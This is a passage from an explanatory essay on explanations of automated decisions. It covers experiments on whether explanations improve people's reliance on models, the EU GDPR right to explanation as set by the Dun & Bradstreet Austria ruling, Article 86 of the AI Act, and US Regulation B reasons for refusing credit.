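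In the experiment, 83 people each saw eight candidates and the model's predictions for them. Besides the predictions, one group saw little except each candidate's details and where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with others, and the real exam results of three similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

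The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other two groups, and was more satisfied with the explanation. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or sex, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule completely.

Correll and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which might have done better. Their model uses only race and sex, so any true counterfactual for a Black man has to change one of them. *Explaining Models* (2019) provides some evidence that such information helps. The gap between participants' fairness ratings for cases affected by a bias and for unaffected cases was largest when they saw how changes to the person's data would alter the prediction. But a model with more features may also have counterfactuals that mention neither race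 nor sex.

Explanations can also change people's opinions about fairness without improving their decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) found this for feature-based explanations, which did not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment with an insulin app in which people tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong, whether or not they had seen an explanation.

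Celar and Byrne's last two experiments suggest that people can reject a bad explanation if they already know roughly what the answer should be. The apps were wrong in every case, and the 370 participants found the explanations less helpful, and agreed with the app less often, when the subject was alcohol than when it was chemicals. But someone who has just been refused a loan seldom knows whether the bank should have granted it.

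### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access the data that organisations hold about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also find out whether an organisation has used automated decision-making on them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and learn the likely consequences. This applies at least to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 15(1)(h) amounted to a right to an explanation.

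In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and the Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

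According to the Court of Justice, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The judgment also describes something close to a counterfactual explanation. The Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This wording allows the national court to accept such an explanation but does not require companies to give one. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court likewise wrote only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

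The judgment does not require a company to report the smallest change, or one that the person can make. But a lender that tried to satisfy it with an explanation like Alice's, which left out her gender, would be taking a risk, because the Court requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. A company that relies on counterfactuals would be safer if it also listed all the personal data used in the decision.

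The Court addressed only some of the aims Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. It did not mention helping them get a better result next time.

The judgment also limits what companies can keep secret, and secrecy was one of the original attractions of counterfactuals for them. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret has to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

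### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies even if the decision is not fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not require counterfactuals or any other specific method.

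Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. Günther and colleagues report that an amendment has since postponed the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. The postponement includes Article 13, which obliges the maker of a system to give its customers the information they need to interpret the output, but not Article 86 itself. If the original date for Article 86 still holds, an employer may owe a rejected applicant an explanation more than a year before the software's maker has to help provide one.

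### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before the GDPR. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application did not meet the lender's internal standards. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, such as credit card balances too high relative to the card limits.

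Unlike counterfactuals, these reasons don't have to include a target. The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough.

The commentary also accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum. The example below uses the lender described earlier, who adds income in thousands of dollars to five points for each year in the current job and requires a total of 65. The averages are invented.

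| | Points for income | Points for years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Average applicant just above the minimum | 42 | 25 | 67 |
| Difference | +3 | −10 | −7 |

The notice would give length of employment as the reason. The counterfactual for the same applicant was that she would have succeeded with another $5,000 of income, although her income is already above the average in the table. Both statements are true, because length of employment is where she compares badly with successful applicants, and the extra income is one change that would have been enough.

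Regulation B is stricter than a counterfactual in that its commentary does not let a lender leave out a principal reason for the refusal. This should make it harder to hide a decisive feature, though the choice of averages still affects which factors count as principal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender is not excused from them because its model is too complicated to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that reason is not the real one. The circulars are guidance, so the Bureau can withdraw them without changing the regulation. The duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it is in the regulation itself, which makes no exception for complex models.

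### No error rates by group

None of these rights entitles someone who has been refused to see how often the model is wrong about different groups. CK could receive a perfect explanation of her own score and still not know whether Dun & Bradstreet wrongly rates women as bad risks more often than it does men.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to give her more than that, including a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used the list to check whether the company applied its rule consistently. But the Court of Justice held that when a company believes such information contains other people's protected data, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see. She could not have calculated error rates even from the full list, because it would not have shown which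 people later paid their bills.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific groups, where appropriate, to the organisations that use the systems, but not to the people those organisations refuse. An American notice of refusal covers only one application. An applicant who suspects that a lender makes more mistakes about people like them therefore needs a regulator, a court or a researcher with access to many other people's records and outcomes.
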